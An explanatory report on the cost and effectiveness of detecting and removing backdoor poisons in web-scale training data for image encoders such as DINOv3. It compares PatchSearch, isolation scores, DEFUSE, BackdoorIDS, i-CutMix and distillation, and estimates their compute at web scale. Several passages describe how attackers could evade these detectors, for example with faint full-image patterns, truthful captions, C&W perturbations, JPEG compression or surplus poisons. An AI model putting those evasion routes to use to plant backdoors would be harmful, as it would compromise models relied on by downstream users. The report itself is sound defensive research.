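A person viewing one picture per second for 2,000 hours a year would need about 235 years to check the 1,689 million pictures in the largest part of the DINOv3 data, and about 2,400 years to check the raw pool behind it. A very large company could hire enough people for the smaller job, but at that speed they would miss many small patches, and a faint color pattern like CTRL's is hard to see at any speed. Checking a random sample doesn't help either, because if 1,000 of the 1,689 million pictures were poisoned, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 0.6% chance of containing even one poison.

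Computers are much cheaper. Deduplication and retrieval for DINOv2 took at most 7,680 V100 GPU-hours for 1.3 billion pictures. At that rate, a similar pass over the largest part of the DINOv3 data would take about 10,000. Siméoni and colleagues report that training their largest network took 61,440 GPU-hours on H100s, which are several times as fast as V100s. Screening would therefore add little to the computation needed for training if a detector only had to run each picture through an existing network once. Most detectors that researchers have tested on backdoors need much more computation than that.

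### Searching for patches

In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) present PatchSearch, a method that relies on the backdoor itself to find the poisons. It has five steps:

1. Train an encoder on the suspect data, poisons included.
2. Use k-means to sort the training pictures into 1,000 clusters. If the encoder has learned the backdoor, many poisons should land close together because of their shared patch.
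3. Pick two pictures from each cluster and find the small square in each that contributes most to its cluster assignment. Paste the square onto 1,000 typical pictures from across the dataset, and count how many of them move into the cluster it came from. A dog's ear will move few of them, but a trigger will move many.
4. Drop the quarter of the clusters with the lowest counts, and repeat step 3 until no clusters remain. Then use the 20 most powerful squares to train a small classifier that checks the whole dataset for similar patches.
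5. Remove every picture the classifier flags, and train a new encoder on the rest.

On ImageNet-100 with about 650 poisons, PatchSearch found 98% of them using a BYOL encoder and 99% using a larger MoCo v3 encoder. About half of the pictures it removed were clean. After retraining, the average number of false positives fell from 2,080 to 33 for BYOL and from 1,709 to 40 for MoCo v3, close to the 25 and 27 for encoders trained without poisons. Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. The method also worked when the researchers added 700 poisoned pictures of a dish, such as steak, that isn't among ImageNet-100's categories.

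PatchSearch removed about 6,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, even when the data was clean, so removals alone are not a sign of an attack. A team would also have to check whether the top 20 squares show the same odd patch, which takes only minutes.

Qian and colleagues got much worse results from PatchSearch on the same ten categories. In their Rottweiler test, only 3 of the 100 top squares contained the trigger, and about 95% of the removed pictures were clean. They blame the way PatchSearch locates the important square. Their method, cluster activation masking, covers different parts of a picture at random and records which masks change the picture's cluster or push it away from the cluster's center. Covering the trigger should return a poisoned picture to the cluster that fits its other content. With this method, 96 of the 100 top squares contained the trigger, and about half of the removed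 pictures were poisons.

Across all ten categories, the attack's average success rate was 39% without a defense, 4.8% after PatchSearch and 0.7% after masking. PatchSearch did worst on laptops, where the attack succeeded 24.5% of the time. Tejankar and colleagues, who developed PatchSearch, had reported an average of 0.8% in a very similar setup, so defenses, like attacks, can perform quite differently when another team tests them.

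Both methods assume that the trigger is a small patch. Attacks such as CTRL spread a faint pattern over the whole picture, so there is no single square to find or cover.

### The first training run

The search itself is fairly cheap on ImageNet-100. It took Tejankar and colleagues 1.5 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with about 16 hours for training the encoder. In each round, the method scores two pictures from every remaining cluster and then keeps three quarters of the clusters, so the total for K clusters is

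2K × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + …) = 8K.

With 1,000 clusters, the method scores 8,000 pictures, or 6% of the dataset. If 1,689 million pictures were divided into 1,000 clusters, each would hold about 1.7 million, and the search would almost certainly miss 1,000 poisons. Keeping the clusters as small as in the experiment would take 13 million of them. The method would then score about 106 million pictures, pasting a square from each onto 1,000 others. That would require encoding 106 billion pictures, while DINOv3's main training phase processed 4.1 billion (though training on a picture takes more computation than encoding it). Tejankar and colleagues got reasonable results with only 316 test pictures, which would cut the work by two thirds.

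The bigger obstacle is that the method requires training an encoder on the suspect data before searching for poisons. Training DINOv3's largest network twice would take about 123,000 GPU-hours, not including the search.

A team could save some of this computing by stopping the first run early. In one BYOL test, the Rottweiler backdoor was already stronger after 60 of the 200 passes than at the end, while the ambulance backdoor needed about 100. Using a smaller encoder for the search is riskier. With a ResNet-18 trained by MoCo v2, only about half of the top 20 squares came from poisoned images, because the backdoor was too weak to stand out. The researchers had to clean that encoder's data with a search based on the larger MoCo v3 network.

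A developer who is going to train the encoder anyway could instead run the search after training, and retrain only if the top squares look suspicious. If there had been no attack, the search would account for most of the extra computation.

### Scoring how isolated a picture is

Huang and colleagues, who found the accidental birthday cake trigger, built their detector for models that learn from captioned pictures. It also needs a model trained on the suspect data, but it replaces the pasting with a much faster calculation. The program compares each picture q with a random batch of 2,048 picture-caption pairs and computes

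score(q) = (1/k) Σ dist_k(q) / dist_k(o).

Here dist_k is the distance from an item to its kth nearest neighbor, o runs over the k nearest neighbors of q, and k is 16. A score well above 1 means q is more isolated than its neighbors. The model tends to place triggered pictures in a region of their own. If only one picture in 10,000 is a poison, a batch will rarely contain two, so a poison's neighbors are usually all clean and far away.

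For an ordinary patch trigger and a ResNet-50, a threshold that caught 95% of the poisons flagged 0.25% of the clean images. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of images and retraining cut the attack's success rate from 100% to zero.

The team reports that screening Conceptual Captions 3M took 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, or one GPU-hour. This covers only the 2.3 million pairs they could still download and excludes the roughly 100 GPU-hours spent training the model. Because every picture is compared with a batch of fixed size, screening time should grow in proportion to the dataset's size. The table extends this and other compute measurements proportionally to 1,689 million pictures.

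| Task | Measured cost | Cost for 1,689 million pictures |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2's deduplication and retrieval | up to 7,680 V100-hours for 1.3 billion | about 10,000 V100-hours |
| Isolation scores | 1 A100-hour for 2.3 million | about 730 A100-hours |
| Training the model behind those scores | 100 A100-hours for 2.3 million | about 73,000 A100-hours |
| Cognitive Distillation | 45 A100-hours for 2.3 million | about 33,000 A100-hours |
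| PatchSearch, search only | 6 RTX 3090-hours for 126,000 | about 80,000 RTX 3090-hours |

Cognitive Distillation, an older detector, searches each picture for the smallest part that preserves the picture's embedding. It needs 100 rounds of adjustment per picture, which is why it takes so much computation.

The 730 GPU-hours would be about 1% of the GPU-hours used to train DINOv3. But the estimate assumes a network as small as a ResNet-50, and training the model takes 100 times as much compute as the scoring. The estimate also assumes that 2,048 random pairs describe an image's surroundings equally well in a dataset 700 times the size, and that the model still maps the poisons to a separate region when they make up a far smaller share of the data.

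A more basic problem for image-only encoders is that the low false-alarm rate comes from attacks that rewrite the captions. Huang and colleagues also tested an attack that left the captions truthful, which is closer to an image-only attack. To catch 95% of those poisons, they had to flag 11% of the clean images with a ResNet-50 and 79% with a vision transformer.

*DEFUSE* reports a test of isolation scores on the original image-only patch attack, with poisons making up 1% of the data. Discarding the 10% of pictures with the highest scores removed only 8.5% of the poisons, slightly fewer than a random choice would have. PatchSearch was instead weak against an attack with captions, finding only 27% of the poisons even with an additional classifier.

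Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who controls the training and tries to make the poisons look less isolated. Detection got slightly better, because lowering a picture's score in one random batch doesn't lower it in others. This is reassuring only about that strategy. An attacker who publishes pictures can more simply leave the captions truthful. In the researchers' experiments, this took about seven times as many poisons but made detection much harder.

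### Learning from examples of tampering

Gupta and Passerone avoid the first training run by using an existing encoder, ImageBind. They embed each picture once and use a standard classifier to sort the embeddings into normal and altered. Their best classifier made no mistakes on held-out pictures after learning from only 100 examples, and it stayed nearly perfect on much larger collections, including two sets of faces. Because this kind of screening needs only one pass per picture, it would take about as much compute as ordinary curation.

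But the altered pictures were adversarial examples, not backdoor poisons. They cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 99.6% to 8.5%. Gupta and Passerone never trained an encoder on them, so nobody knows whether they would plant a backdoor. The changes can affect pixels anywhere in the picture, and ImageBind evidently responds to them. A pasted patch is more like ordinary picture content, so ImageBind might well place a Rottweiler with a sticker among the other Rottweilers.

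The classifier had also been trained on examples of the alteration it was meant to detect, whereas a team screening web data doesn't know what the trigger looks like. It still did well on pictures altered by a simpler method, but less well on those altered by C&W, a method designed to keep the changes as small as possible. An attacker who knew about the detector could therefore evade it more often by switching to C&W.

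### A thousand poisons and 1.7 million false alarms

Even an excellent detector mostly flags clean pictures when poisons are rare. Suppose it catches a share r of the m poisons and wrongly flags a share a of the other pictures in a set of N. The chance that a flagged picture is a poison is then

r·m / (r·m + a·(N − m)).

If a dataset of 1.689 billion images contained 1,000 poisons, a detector that catches 99% of poisons and flags 0.1% of clean images would flag 990 poisons and about 1.69 million clean images. Only about one flagged image in 1,700 would be a poison, so the list alone would be useless for tracing an attacker.

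The same detector would work very well as a filter. Deleting everything it flags would remove 0.1% of the data and leave ten poisons. Human review would also become feasible again, since one person viewing one image per second could check the 1.69 million flagged images in about 12 weeks. That might be enough to spot a recurring visible patch and find out who posted it.

Real detectors have higher false-alarm rates. Tejankar and colleagues removed roughly 0.4–0.6% of the clean images when ImageNet-100 contained 650 poisons, and 5% when it contained none. At web scale, 5% would be about 84 million images. A team that already discards most of its raw pool could still tolerate that loss.

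Missed poisons can be a bigger problem than false alarms. In the test with 1% poisons, the *DEFUSE* method found 44% of the poisons, but removing them lowered the attack's success rate only from 51% to 49%. Training an additional classifier using 10,000 clean pictures raised detection to 99.8% and reduced the success rate to 0.1%. A filter that removes half of the poisons may therefore achieve almost nothing if the attacker has supplied more than the attack needs.

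An average false-alarm rate can also hide heavy losses among rare subjects. A detector that flags isolated pictures may flag an unusual animal or device because the data contain few others like it. If all 1.69 million false alarms fell on categories with 2,000 pictures each, they would remove about 840 categories entirely. False alarms could also help an attacker whose trigger the detector misses. If a rare subject had 650 poisons and 1,000 clean pictures, wrongly removing half of the clean ones would raise the poisons' share from 39% to 57%.

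Some evidence suggests that such damage isn't inevitable. Huang and colleagues removed 10% of Conceptual Captions, then fitted linear classifiers for seven standard tests, including car models and traffic signs. In the patch experiment, average accuracy was 57.7%, compared with 57.9% without the filter. Many of the removed pictures were placeholders for deleted images, so their loss did no harm. But neither these tests nor ImageNet-100, whose categories are all about the same size, can show how filtering affected subjects with only a few hundred pictures.

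### Weakening a backdoor without finding the poisons

A team can also leave the poisons in the data and make it harder for the encoder to learn from them. Tejankar and colleagues tried i-CutMix, which pastes a random piece of another picture onto each training picture. With MoCo v3, i-CutMix cut the average number of false positives from 1,709 to 242 and raised accuracy on ordinary pictures by 5 points. Combining it with PatchSearch reduced the false positives to 19.

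i-CutMix may work by making the encoder rely on the whole picture instead of one small region. In a Rottweiler test, pasting black boxes or random noise instead of pieces of other images barely weakened the backdoor, so covering parts of the picture isn't enough. The defense adds almost no computation, but the tests covered only pasted patches. It might be less effective against attacks that use composite images, such as CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment.

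Distillation removes a backdoor after training. Saha and colleagues trained a new network to imitate the embeddings of the poisoned encoder, using only clean pictures. None of these contained the trigger, so the new network had little chance to learn the response to it. The results depended heavily on how many clean pictures were available.

| Encoder | Clean pictures, as a share of ImageNet-100 | False positives | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
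|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no defense | – | 1,683 | 50.1% |
| Distilled | 25% | 38 | 44.6% |
| Distilled | 10% | 45 | 38.3% |
| Distilled | 5% | 54 | 32.1% |
| Retrained after PatchSearch | none needed | 50 | 49.4% |

Even 5% clean pictures was enough to remove most of the backdoor, but accuracy fell by 18 points. A quarter of the largest part of the DINOv3 data would be more than 400 million pictures, and no trusted collection is close to that size. ImageNet-22k, with 14.2 million pictures, would be less than 1% of that part. The experiment used only one dataset, so it doesn't show whether the result depends on the share of clean pictures or on their number.

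Distillation doesn't require knowing the trigger, so changing the trigger's appearance may not help an attacker much, but getting poisons into the trusted pictures might. A team that distills on web pictures, as Chaybouti and colleagues did with DINOv3, can't rely on distillation for this protection.

A developer with enough labeled pictures can also adjust the whole encoder instead of keeping it frozen. In the MoCo v3 tests, this reduced false positives from 1,709 to 686, but much of the backdoor survived. The developer also loses the convenience of using one encoder for many purposes.

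### Checking the finished encoder and its inputs

The method in *DEFUSE* tests whether an embedding still describes the picture it came from. Its makers fine-tuned an image generator to turn the suspect encoder's embeddings back into pictures. An embedding of a clean picture of a car should produce something like a car. If a trigger has made the encoder treat the car as a Rottweiler, the generator should draw a dog or something meaningless. A second, trusted encoder φ measures the match as

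s(x) = cos(φ(x), φ(G(f(x)))),

where f is the suspect encoder and G the generator. A low score suggests a trigger.

On the original patch attack, this method caught 85% of the triggered pictures, and 81% of the pictures it flagged had a trigger. The test apparently used equal numbers of clean and triggered pictures, in which case the method wrongly flagged about 20% of the clean ones. In ordinary data, where triggers are rare, nearly all the pictures it flagged would be clean.

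Generating a picture takes at least 20 steps for the best results. Assuming this takes one second per picture, screening 1,689 million pictures would take about 470,000 GPU-hours, nearly eight times as many as training DINOv3. The method is therefore better suited to checking a limited number of suspicious pictures. It also used DINOv2 as the trusted encoder, so a team that suspected DINOv2 would need a different one.

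Adaptive attacks weakened the method but didn't defeat it. When the researchers added noise computed to make the original and generated pictures match, the detector's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random triggered picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, fell to 0.78. Adding ordinary random noise to the pictures brought it back to 0.90. Adding as many as 30,000 poisons to the generator's training data made little difference.

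*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks pictures as they arrive at a working system. It divides a picture into 256 squares and covers three quarters of them one by one, encoding the picture after each step. The embedding of a clean picture drifts gradually, while that of a triggered picture should barely move until enough of the trigger is covered, and then jump. The program flags the picture if the embeddings form more than one cluster.

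This check needs no clean data and no retraining. In five tests it caught 83–97% of triggered pictures but flagged 17–28% of clean ones. If one upload in 10,000 carried a trigger, the check would raise about 1,800 to 3,000 false alarms for every trigger caught. For one vision transformer, a coarser grid of 64 squares lowered false alarms from 26% to 7%, but it also lowered the share of triggers caught from 96% to 86%. Each check took between 0.03 and 3.2 seconds on one consumer graphics card, which is acceptable for many services. Checking 1,689 million training pictures, even at 0.2 seconds each, would take about 94,000 GPU-hours.

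In all these tests, the attacker controlled the encoder's training and could make the trigger dominate the embedding. Poisoned web images usually plant a weaker backdoor, which may not produce such a clear jump. Heavy JPEG compression also defeated the detector on the vision transformer, so an attacker might evade it by uploading a low-quality file, if the trigger still works after compression.
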